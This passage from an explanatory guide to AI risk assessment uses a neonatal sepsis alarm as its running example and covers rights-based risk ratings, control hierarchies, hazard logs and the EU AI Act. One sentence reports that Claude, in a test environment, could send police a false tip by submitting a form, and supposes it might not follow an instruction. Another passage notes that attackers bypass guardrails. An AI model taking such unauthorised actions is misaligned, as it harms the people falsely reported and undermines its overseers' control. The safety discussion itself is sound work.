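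The product also leaves out who suffers the harm. A hundred unnecessary blood tests are a nuisance if they are spread over 100 infants, but if ten infants had ten tests each, the blood loss could become dangerous.

Gasiola and colleagues are most concerned about extreme harms with very low probabilities. If the serious injury had a probability of 1 in 100,000, its expected risk would be 0.001, and an assessor who set the threshold at 0.01 would classify the risk as minimal.

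#### Putting severity first

Alternatively, an assessor can judge severity before probability by setting a severity threshold, examining every harm above it, and only then estimating how likely those harms are. This makes sense when probabilities are hard or impossible to estimate, because the assessor spends effort on the most severe harms. On the neonatal ward, the assessor would investigate every way an infant could die before considering the number of blood tests.

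The order in which a team assesses severity and probability affects the result. A team that starts with probability would set aside a rare fatal failure before anyone considered how bad it was. Starting with severity avoids this, but it may exclude small harms that are very common. For example, a severity threshold could exclude unnecessary blood tests even if half of all infants had one. A team can partly correct for this by judging the total harm to each infant over a whole stay.

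Judgments of severity also depend partly on probability. A team can imagine some way for almost any fault to lead to a death, and if every hazard passes the threshold, the team has no way to choose between them. It could consider only outcomes with a credible chain of events, but deciding what is credible involves a rough estimate of probability.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act implies a severity-first approach. With certain exceptions, the Act prohibits the police from using real-time biometric systems to identify people in public places, and it does not first require an estimate of how likely harm is. It also lists uses of AI that count as high-risk because their effects could be severe. Providers can then argue that a particular system on the list poses no significant risk, and a low probability of harm can support that argument.

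This is a plausible reading of how the Act classifies systems, but the Act defines risk only as a "combination" of probability and severity. Legislators may have prohibited some practices because they considered the harm both severe and likely. Some of the prohibitions also mention likelihood, which Gasiola and colleagues interpret as a second step after severity.

### Rating risks to rights

The definition of risk is harder to apply when the harm is interference with a right. Mantelero's May 2026 guidance for EU-funded researchers offers a method, although it is expert advice and not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. Each rating reflects the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the effort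 needed to undo it.

The assessors don't convert the ratings to numbers or average them across rights. Suppose they rate the sepsis system's risk to the right to life as very high, and its risks to data protection, family life and non-discrimination as low. If they did convert these ratings to 4, 1, 1 and 1, the average would be

(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75

The average of 1.75 is slightly below medium, although the system might kill someone. A system with a medium risk to all four rights would score 2 and appear more dangerous. A provider could also lower the score by listing rights that the system barely affects. Four more low ratings would reduce it to about 1.4, although the risk to infants would be the same.

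Mantelero had already rejected composite scores in the 2024 article, arguing that a low risk to one right cannot compensate for a high risk to another. The 2026 guidance also criticises assessing every right through a data protection assessment. According to Rijo, it argues that this obscures the reasoning about rights other than data protection, which receive limited attention in practice.

In *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, an interview with the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT), Mantelero explains the choice of four levels by noting that people tend to choose the middle level when there are three or five. An even number removes that option, though an assessor can still hesitate between medium and high. The authority's own method, developed by a working group that Mantelero led, uses the same kind of scale and has been tried on real cases in education, social benefits,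 hiring and biomedical research. These cases show that organisations can use the method, but not that its ratings match what later happens to people.

In October 2026 the authority released free software for the method. Users select the affected rights, enter four ratings for each and add protective measures, and the software then recalculates the residual risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If a user assumes that a training course will halve the risk, the software will report a lower residual risk even if the course doesn't work.

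#### Absolute and qualified rights

A risk rating does not determine whether an interference with a right is allowed. *AI Risk Management* distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in a declared emergency, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is a standard example of an absolute right, and privacy is a qualified one.

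For qualified rights, courts use a proportionality test. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts: the aim must be legitimate, the measure must be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and the benefits must outweigh the harm to the right. The sepsis system collects data about infants to prevent deaths, which is a legitimate aim. The measure is suitable if the alarm leads to earlier treatment. If the developers also wanted the parents' psychiatric records, they would have to show that the model needed them. If it worked equally well without them, collecting them would fail the necessity test, however securely the hospital stored them.

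Ferrigno and colleagues prefer to compare specific scenarios instead of calculating a score. In their example, a university uses AI to allocate scholarships. If the university asks for students' consent and stores little data, the system promotes privacy. If the university does not ask for consent and allocates the money by income, the system promotes social assistance but compromises privacy. Allocating the money by academic performance instead promotes merit but also compromises privacy. The comparison shows what the university would sacrifice with each choice, but not which system it should choose. New evidence, such as signs of bias, can overturn an earlier conclusion.

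This kind of balancing assumes that any right can be limited, so it cannot apply to the rights that the draft standard treats as absolute. A designer should therefore rule out a system whose purpose requires violating such a right, whatever its benefits. Accidental violations are harder to deal with. For example, software that schedules care in a prison could leave a prisoner in degrading conditions through an unlikely series of errors. If even a tiny probability of this were unacceptable, nobody could build the software, and the prisoners might be worse off. Gasiola and colleagues allow a very low probability to reduce the level of risk even when the core of a right is at stake, though the system may still need regulation.

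#### Can rights be quantified?

Gasiola and colleagues cite several legal scholars (Gellert, Yeung and Bygrave, and Malgieri and Santos) who doubt that anyone can meaningfully measure harm to a right. One reason is that many harms are intangible. People whose data a company exposes may lose control over part of their lives, or become more cautious about what they say, without any visible damage. There is also no common unit of measurement. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not quantify the Act's impact on fundamental rights, at least in money. If rights are moral boundaries, as Yeung and Bygrave argue, putting a price on them suggests that anyone who can pay may cross them.

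Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such measurements. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to another country. Courts also have to judge how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate. An assessor can rank interferences by seriousness even without putting a monetary value on them. Applying the Act also requires some form of measurement, since it imposes different duties on systems with different levels of risk.

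The example of damages is weaker than it seems, because a court awards damages after a violation. The €400 award does not allow the Commission to transfer another person's data by paying another €400.

The argument from ranking is stronger, but it supports only limited quantification. A ranking, like the severity scores in an FMEA, gives only the order of the harms, so it does not determine which numbers to multiply by the probabilities.

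Gasiola and colleagues want to go further and compare the expected risk with the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. A ranking is not enough for that comparison, because the assessor has to decide how much weight to give each of these relative to the others. They acknowledge that the choice of method is political, and warn that providers who choose their own may pick one that understates their risks.

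An assessor can count how many people a system is likely to affect and rank how seriously it interferes with each right. These figures help affected people challenge a provider's claims, but adding them up across different rights is much harder to defend.

### How often assessors agree

Assessors who rate the same system separately can disagree, and how often they disagree depends on what they are rating. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a test in which two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Of their 30 pairs of scores, 60% matched exactly and 96.7% were within one level of each other. Two people choosing at random on this scale would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, so the 96.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The assessors disagreed most when documents described a control but nothing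 showed that the developers enforced it.

Detailed questions can produce much closer agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people rated threats by answering 21 specific questions about each. The researchers used a formula to calculate severity from the answers, and the result matched the original assessor's severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). The participants did not have to agree on how much each answer should count, because the weights were already fixed in the formula.

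Agreement was far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Their agreement on both severity and likelihood was no better than chance, and they agreed least on the items with the highest stakes. They disagreed in consistent ways because they had different views on what an AI system should do for someone in distress.

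If one expert rates a response as harmless and another rates it as very dangerous, the average describes a moderate danger that neither believes in. More training in using the scale would probably not resolve this disagreement. Assessors should record their ratings separately before discussing them, and then find out why they differ. Sometimes one of them has missed a fact, such as how quickly a nurse can reach an incubator. If they still disagree once they have the same facts, the people who decide what is acceptable need to know about the disagreement.

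### Deciding what is acceptable

*AI Risk Management* requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A single limit for all AI systems would make little sense, since a hospital may reasonably accept a risk in treating a dangerous infection that nobody would accept from a music app. But without fixed levels, two providers of similar alarms could set very different limits, and both could say they had followed the standard.

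For the sepsis system, the criteria might include the following, with invented limits:

- With the alarm, fewer infants must receive late treatment than on a comparable ward without it, and no identified group of infants may be worse off.
- For each infection that clinicians treat earlier because of the alarm, it may cause at most ten unnecessary blood tests.
- Nobody may use the infants' data for any purpose other than their care and checking the alarm.

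Only the first two criteria involve numbers. The third is a rule, and a good result elsewhere cannot make up for breaking it. The team should also decide in advance what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If a trial is too small to show whether infants with heart defects are worse off, treating the first criterion as failed would give the provider a reason to run a larger trial.

The draft addresses each remaining risk separately from the overall residual risk, because individually acceptable risks can add up. If a system had ten independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring an infant, the overall chance of such an injury would be almost 1 in 100. A provider that checked each hazard only against its own limit could miss this combined risk.

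#### Who should set the criteria

The provider knows the system best, which is a good reason to involve it in the assessment. But it also earns money when the system passes, and may not know enough about the people at risk. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed people who work with high-risk AI. It found that providers were generally aware of risks to privacy and non-discrimination, but many did not consider other rights. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education.

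Regulators are more independent and can apply the same limits to competing products. But they cannot write a limit for every ward, and a limit they set today may be too lax once better alarms exist. The people at risk have the strongest claim to be heard, though they may disagree. The draft standard says consultation is useful when defining the criteria, but a provider could consult parents and then ignore them.

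It would be reasonable to divide the task among the law, the hospital and the provider. The law should set the limits that no provider may exceed, such as those that protect absolute rights. Within those limits, the hospital should decide with clinicians and parents' representatives how to weigh blood tests against earlier treatment, since they will live with the result. The provider should supply the evidence and explain what each limit would mean in practice. If the parties cannot agree, the hospital should publish the reasons for its choice.

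#### Whether benefits to some can offset harm to others

A risk to a person is fairly easy to justify when that person also receives the benefit. The alarm gives some protection even to an infant who has an unnecessary blood test, much as a medicine benefits the patient who accepts its side effects.

The problem is harder when a system helps some people and harms others. Suppose ten of 100 infants with sepsis have heart defects. Without the alarm, 40 infants receive late treatment, including four with heart defects. With the alarm, the total falls to 25, but the number with heart defects rises to seven, because the model often misses their infections and nurses have come to rely on the alarm.

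Ferrigno and colleagues include a balancing test in which large benefits can make a system suitable despite its risks. A hospital that compared only the totals would accept this alarm, since 15 fewer infants would receive late treatment. Rejecting it and continuing without AI would also hurt people, because 18 infants without heart defects would then face avoidable delays in treatment.

The infants with heart defects nevertheless bear a higher risk so that others can be safer. They did not agree to this, and they were already in more danger than most. The provider's profits and the hospital's savings are even weaker justifications, because they make no infant safer. Gasiola and colleagues include providers' regulatory costs when they explain how the Act classifies systems. Legislators may need to consider such costs, but a provider that gave them the same weight in its own assessment could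 excuse almost any risk that was expensive to reduce.

The team should therefore count benefits to others only after looking for a way to avoid the trade-off, and the risk to the group made worse off should still have a fixed upper limit. In this case the hospital could exclude infants with heart defects from the alarm and keep checking them on the old schedule. If the nurses kept to that schedule, late treatments in this group would return to four, and the other infants would still benefit from the alarm.

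## Turning the findings into design decisions

When a team judges a risk too high, the cheapest response is usually to add a sentence to the manual. To avoid defaulting to that, product safety engineers consider control measures in a fixed order. Ziosi and colleagues explain that Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last.

The manufacturer of the hammer with the weak head would therefore look first for a better material, then consider a sleeve to hold any fragments, and only then consider printing a warning to wear goggles. Better steel protects even a user who is tired, careless or unable to read. A sleeve can wear out, or the user can take it off. A warning protects only people who read it, remember it and have goggles.

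The EU's AI Act sets out a similar order. Under *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must apply mitigation and control measures to risks "that cannot be eliminated". They must also supply information and, where appropriate, training. This puts design before mitigation, since mitigation covers only the risks that remain after design. The place of information is less clear, because providers must always supply it. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, instead says that the article itself sets no priority and that the order comes from standards such as the draft *AI Risk Management*.

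### Three kinds of measure for a missed infection

In the sepsis system, the model can miss an infection that the clinicians then overlook too. The developers and the hospital could respond in several ways.

| Kind of measure | On the ward | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | The screen shows no score between alarms, and the system sends no scores to the software that plans nurses' shifts | Nurses may still take silence as good news |
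| Protective measure | A timer prompts a nurse to examine every infant at fixed intervals, whatever the model's estimate | On a busy night, a nurse may dismiss the prompt without examining the infant |
| Information and training | Staff learn what share of infections the model misses, and practise on simulated cases in which no alarm sounds | A temporary nurse may not have had the training |

The design measures remove two ways a wrong estimate could reduce the attention an infant gets. No design can make the model detect every infection, but the timer gives the ward another chance to find those it misses.

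A hospital would normally use all three kinds of measure. The order is useful because, before relying on a warning, the team has to explain why it could not use a better measure.

A team can look for candidate designs using the four aims that Hong and colleagues set for their hiking app: prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. With a language model's help, they found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard, though some were impractical. To limit the loss on the ward, the hospital might keep a first dose of antibiotics near the cots, so that an infant whose infection was noticed late would not also have to wait for the pharmacy.

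### What inherently safe design can mean for AI

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defines inherently safe design as excluding a potential hazard from the system instead of controlling it. It proposes using models that people can interpret and leaving out input variables that have no causal relation to the outcome. An infection can change an infant's heart rate in any hospital, so a model that predicts infection can rely on heart rate more safely than on orders for blood cultures, which also depend on local habits.

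Explaining a complex model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. A clinician could receive a sensible explanation for an estimate that the model reached in some other way.

Other options change the system's role more than its mathematics. A provider can narrow the system's purpose, for example by excluding infants with heart defects if the model often misses their infections. An exclusion that appears only in the manual is information for users, but it becomes part of the design if the software will not start for an infant whose record shows a heart defect.

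Collecting less data also removes hazards, since nobody can steal a record the hospital never made. However, some data helps reveal harm. If the developers did not know which infants had heart defects, they could not check whether the model missed more infections among those infants.

Giving a system less authority limits the harm its mistakes can cause. A false alarm harms an infant only if a clinician acts on it, whereas a system that ordered antibiotics by itself could harm the infant directly. Similarly, Claude could not have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip if Anthropic's test environment had blocked it from submitting forms. Telling Claude not to submit forms would have been a weaker safeguard, because it might not have complied.

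Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. A benefits office could have a model flag a claim for review while payments continue. If the office stopped them by mistake, it could repay the money later, but a family that had lost its home in the meantime might not get it back. Designers therefore need to check whether the person can recover, as well as whether the software can undo its action.

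A simpler model is easier to inspect, but it may miss more infections. The team should compare how many infants would receive late treatment with each model before deciding that the simpler one is safer.

The team should include options without AI in the same comparison, such as spending the money on another nurse or examining every infant more often. An alarm may improve care on an understaffed ward but be no better than proper staffing.

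### Models without a fixed use

The provider of a general-purpose model cannot narrow the model's purpose to one kind of patient. Ziosi and colleagues say filtering the training data is the measure closest to inherently safe design, because it can stop a model from learning, for example, how to carry out a chemical attack. Emerging evidence suggests that filtering can reliably keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filters also make errors, particularly because internet text comes in many languages and a passage's harm can depend on who reads it and why.

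This weakens the reasoning behind the order, which assumes that measures built into a product are the most likely to keep working. A developer often cannot tell in advance whether changing the data will work better than a later measure.

The later measures have problems too. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" a dangerous capability, but determined users can restore it with prompts or further training. Monitoring reduces harm only if someone responds in time. Guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, can let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones. In one public competition, participants successfully attacked models that companies had released more than 60,000 times.

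The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that risk management strategies from other fields, including safety by design, can be applied to general-purpose AI. This is plausible because companies often build these models into products with a specific use. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise nurses' notes. The hospital can give the model read-only access to one ward's notes, so that even a successful attack could not alter a prescription or expose patients on other wards. It can set this limit without knowing everything the model can do.

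This reply doesn't cover harm that requires no further product, such as a chatbot helping someone to make a poison. In such cases, the model's developer has to act. The order is still a sensible one in which to try measures, but each measure needs its own evidence. A developer that filters the training data first should not assume that this has made the model safe.

### Tracing a hazard to a tested change

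Researchers have published this work in detail for another sepsis system, the AI Clinician. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for adults in intensive care. The system learned from hospital records which doses should earn the highest total reward, and its developers based the reward on whether patients survived for 90 days.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous scenarios in which a patient gets too much or too little treatment. In one, a patient with very low blood pressure receives no vasopressors and little or no fluid, which can lead to organ failure and death. Clinicians had treated patients this way at 15,630 of the 29,089 points in the records where blood pressure was that low.

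The researchers therefore required the AI Clinician to avoid recommending any of the four unsafe decisions. They changed the reward to subtract 30 points for each one, retrained the system, and counted the unsafe decisions again.

| Source of the decisions | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
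| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The modified system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but the original system had already achieved more than half of that reduction. The new reward removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, or about 6% of the original system's total.

The other 18,929 remain as residual risk because a penalty discourages a recommendation without ruling it out. The developers could instead block every recommendation that matches a scenario. That would sometimes be wrong, since clinicians may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain. But a block seems worth testing, because the system only advises and a clinician could still choose the blocked treatment.

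Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions in the training data, so the results might differ for new patients. They did not assess patient outcomes after safe or unsafe decisions, and some decisions they labelled unsafe may have been justified. They compared the system with clinicians, whereas Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

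The constraints also apply only to the system's recommendations. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that methods centred on the AI function, including the one Festor and colleagues used, do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. A complete trace for the AI Clinician would include tests of what doctors do with its advice.

### The hazard log and the risk management file

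Teams record this chain in the hazard log. An entry for the preterm infants' system might look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | H-07 |
| Hazard | The model gives a low likelihood of sepsis for an infant who has it |
| Hazardous situation | No alarm sounds and clinicians notice the infection late (20 in 1,000 infants) |
| Requirement | At most 15 in 1,000 infants may be in this situation |
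| Design change | A timer, which the model cannot reset, prompts regular examinations |
| Evidence that it is in place | The prompt appeared on time in all 200 test runs |
| Evidence that it works | In simulations, nurses noticed 24% of missed infections late, down from 40% |
| Residual risk | 12 in 1,000 infants in the hazardous situation; about 1.2 in 1,000 die or suffer lasting injury |
| New hazard | H-12: examinations take nurses away from other care |
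| Accepted by | A named physician, with the date and reasons |

The two kinds of evidence need separate fields because a measure can be in place without having any effect. For example, the timer could pass all 200 runs on a ward where nurses dismiss every prompt.

The log also helps people who join the project later. An engineer who wants to remove the timer because nurses find it annoying can look up H-07, see which infants the timer protects, and work out what would have to replace it.

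The log is part of the risk management file, which *AI Risk Management* defines as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. For H-07, the file would hold the simulation report, the test plan and the minutes of the meeting where the risk was accepted. The draft also has a clause on the completeness of risk control. Numbered entries make completeness easier to check because a hazard with no measure and no signature stands out.

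These files are usually internal, so a hospital that buys a system may not know which faults the provider has already found. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public counterpart, the Hazard-Aware System Card. Each safety hazard would get its own identifier, much as security flaws in software already do, and the card would record which ones the developer had fixed. A hospital could then check whether its version included a particular fix, although the card would omit anything the developer didn't report.

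### When a control creates a new risk

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed infections but increases false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infants develop sepsis, and clinicians notice in time 60% of the infections that the alarm misses.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Infections the alarm detects | 50 | 70 |
| Infants treated late | 20 | 12 |
| Healthy infants with a false alarm | 90 | 270 |

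If every false alarm leads to a blood test, lowering the threshold prevents eight late treatments and causes 180 more unnecessary tests, or 22.5 for each late treatment prevented. That is more than twice the limit for a hospital that allows ten unnecessary tests per infection treated earlier, but the hospital might not notice if it only evaluates the alarm as a whole. Without any alarm, 40 infants would be treated late. The alarm with the lower threshold brings 28 of those treatments forward and causes 270 unnecessary tests, an average of about 9.6 per treatment, which is within the limit.

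This calculation also assumes that clinicians keep responding to alarms. If three times as many false alarms led them to dismiss 20% of the correct ones, 14 more infants would be treated late, bringing the total to 26, which is worse than with the higher threshold. The lower threshold would lose its advantage once clinicians dismissed more than about 11% of correct alarms. Festor and colleagues cite a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury that showed possible harm in some settings.

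If the timer adds four five-minute examinations a night for each of 20 infants, nurses spend an extra 6 hours and 40 minutes examining them. The frequent handling also disturbs the rest that preterm infants need. The hospital might accept either the timer or the lower threshold alone, but the two together might leave nurses too little time to give medicines safely.

The team has to judge the risk that remains from each hazard and, after choosing all its measures, the overall residual risk. Under Article 9, both must be acceptable, and providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact. VDE adds that a provider may not put a system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. In that case the team has to return to the design, even if every entry in the log is signed.

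### Do assessments change products?

In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) watched 12 professional designers invent AI products for students or city residents, using cards that connect values, such as autonomy, with possible harms. One designer had sketched a feature that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card beside another card, the designer realised that the feature took the choice away from the student, and restructured the whole concept. The designers often revised or removed automated or intrusive features.

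Designers who looked at harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantive revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who looked later. This fits the idea that people change a concept more readily before they have settled on it. But the designers chose when to use the cards, so those who used them early may have been more willing to revise anyway. The averages also can't come from a simple count of revisions per person, because no whole number of revisions divided among 12 or fewer people gives either figure.

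The exercise lasted about 45 minutes and nobody built the products, so it is evidence that considering harm can change a sketch, but not that doing so makes a finished product safer.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to help decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, an employee checked the applications it selected, and the city would decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot, and the city scrapped the system.

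The assessment changed the outcome twice, even though the city had already spent a great deal of time and money. Its weakness is that the pilot processed real applications, so some people may have faced an unjustified investigation before the city stopped it. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. One failed model is not enough to answer that question, but it shows that careful development does not guarantee a system worth using.

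There is little evidence beyond individual cases that methods for evaluating AI systems work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that most of these methods lack evidence that they are usable or effective. Their own method identified problems in a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance. They did not try to establish that a better development process causes better results, which would take long studies in several fields.

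### Deciding not to build

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems. It includes 91 cases from AIAAIC, the incident collection that RiskLens also uses. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these cases, and organisations abandoned 77 of the 91 systems (85%) only after deployment. Unreleased systems rarely cause reported incidents, so these figures don't show that most decisions to stop come late.

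In a survey, 28 practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had dropped, many before release, and five that had continued although the practitioners thought they should stop. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of these 17 cases, while development problems, such as unsuitable data or poor performance, were a factor in 14. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, but it suggests that a designer who wants to stop a harmful project may have a better chance by also pointing out that the data cannot support it or that maintenance will cost too much.

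Most of the practitioners reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Chappidi and Singh cite research showing that most toolkits for responsible AI assume the organisation has already decided to build. A team may therefore complete every form without asking whether the ward needs an alarm.

Even someone who objects may lack the authority to stop the work. One practitioner warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge that teams on tight commercial schedules may find it a burden to pause and reflect. In an earlier survey, 30 designers rated the first version of the researchers' toolkit 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but 5.57 for likelihood of adoption. Most were reluctant to leave their usual software to use it.

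Teams facing a deadline also tend to reverse the order of control measures. A week before launch, the sepsis team had time to add a warning to the manual, but not to collect more records of infants with heart defects or redesign the screen. To avoid this, the hospital could decide at the start which results would postpone the launch, and name someone who can postpone it without the project manager's consent.

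Dropped systems can also return, or continue elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, where one had killed a pedestrian, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend writing down the conditions for reconsidering a system. If the hospital abandoned the alarm because the model missed too many infections in infants with heart defects, the condition should be new evidence about those infants. Otherwise, a new manager with a larger budget could restart the project with the same hazard.

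## When to assess, and whose duty it is

A design is easiest to change at the start, when the team knows least about its effects. By the time those effects are clear, the system may be hard to change because hospitals, for example, have bought it, trained their staff on it and cut a night shift. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on technology policy now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

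When the sepsis developers were deciding what should count as an infection in the training data, switching from positive laboratory tests to a broader definition would have taken little more than a discussion with clinicians. After release, the same change would mean relabelling the records, retraining the model, repeating the tests and updating every hospital's software. But at the start nobody could have said how many infections the narrower definition would miss.

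A weak suspicion can still justify an early change. Suppose a change costs €5,000 at the concept stage and €200,000 after release, and *p* is the probability that it will turn out to be necessary. Making it early is cheaper on average if

*p* × 200,000 > 5,000

which means that *p* only has to exceed 2.5%. Counting the infants who might suffer before a late correction would lower the threshold further. If the early change cost €150,000, *p* would have to exceed 75% on cost alone, and the team might sensibly wait for results from a prototype. The calculation assumes that the change has no drawbacks, but a broader definition of infection might cause more false alarms.

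Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct. For example, a hospital could keep its old schedule of checks for the alarm's first year, so that it could switch the alarm off without rehiring nurses.

### What each stage can show

| Stage | What a team can learn | What it can still change easily |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whom the system could affect, which rights are at stake, what went wrong with similar systems, and whether the ward needs AI | The purpose, the outcome the model predicts, and whether to build it |
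| Prototype | How many infections the model misses in past records, in which infants, and how nurses respond in simulations | The inputs, the alarm threshold and the screen |
| Real-world test | How nurses behave on real shifts, and how often false alarms interrupt them | The threshold, the training and the hospital's rules |
| After release | Rare injuries, habits that develop over months, and differences between hospitals | Settings and instructions, since deeper changes need new tests |

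Teams sometimes discover a problem late only because nobody looked earlier. The developers of the care-management algorithm could have questioned their use of costs at the concept stage, and used hospital records to check a prototype for bias before releasing the product.

Even a trial with several hundred infants can easily miss rare harms. If the alarm seriously injured one infant in 1,000, fifty wards with 200 infants a year each would together see about ten injuries a year. But each ward would see only one every five years on average, so no ward would be likely to notice a pattern. Someone has to collect the reports in one place, and the provider is the obvious candidate because it deals with all the wards.

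### When to reopen an assessment

An assessment describes a particular system in a particular setting, so a change to either can make it out of date. On the neonatal ward, any of these should reopen it:

- The developers retrain the model or add inputs, such as nursing notes.
- The hospital uses the alarm for infants born at 36 weeks.
- Other software starts using the model's scores, for example to plan shifts.
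- The ward loses night staff or buys monitors that record heart rate differently.
- Late treatments exceed the number in the hazard log.

The last of these needs a threshold. The example entry in the hazard log allowed for late treatment of 12 infants in every 1,000. If a ward counted five late treatments among its first 100 infants, the estimate would probably be wrong for that ward, because chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time. But among 50 such wards, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one would reach five through bad luck. One ward's result is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to withdraw the alarm everywhere.

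Developers who reopen an assessment may need to repeat only part of it. If they change the colour of a button, they might need to review only the hazards that involve the screen. If the hospital starts using the alarm for older infants, they would have to go back to the model's training data.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or assessing creditworthiness. It also treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product and affects safety, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, an example from the European Commission's *AI Act*. The sepsis alarm would most likely qualify as part of a regulated product if it needed independent approval as a medical device.

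| | Article 9 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| Which systems | Listed uses and most regulated products | Listed uses only, excluding critical infrastructure |
| When | Throughout the life cycle | Before first use, with updates |
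| What it covers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Effects on fundamental rights |
| Required result | Acceptable residual risk | A completed assessment, sent to the authority that supervises the market |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 December 2027 |

Article 9, in the European Commission's current text, requires a provider to plan risk management as a continuous process and review it regularly. The provider must test the system before release and, as appropriate, at any time during development, and must use data collected after release to look for further risks. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could therefore have to redesign a misleading screen, but would not have to hire more nurses for a hospital that uses the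 system.

*Article 27* requires the deployer to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model. The provider should find out whether the model underestimates some applicants' ability to repay. The bank should find out how a refusal affects its customers and whether its staff have time to reconsider refusals. Neither can do the other's work well, so each needs the other's results. If the provider does not disclose that the model is unreliable for recent migrants, the bank may not think to give them a quick way to appeal.

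A provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, whereas a deployer must describe the risks and notify the authority. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer has to abandon the system, and the deployer does not need the authority's permission to start using it. Other laws may still forbid the use, for example because it is discriminatory.

Some deployers have no duty under Article 27. An ordinary private company that sorts CVs with AI does not have to make this assessment, even though its software is high-risk. A hospital using the sepsis alarm would apparently be exempt too, if the alarm counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device. Protection of the infants' rights would then depend on the provider's work under Article 9, on data protection law and on whatever the hospital chose to do.

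A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then requires the original provider to tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and failure modes.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main rules, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

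By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of Article 9. Medical device makers could then avoid analysing the same injury twice. But the exemption applies only as far as the protection is equivalent, so they may still need to analyse risks to rights separately.

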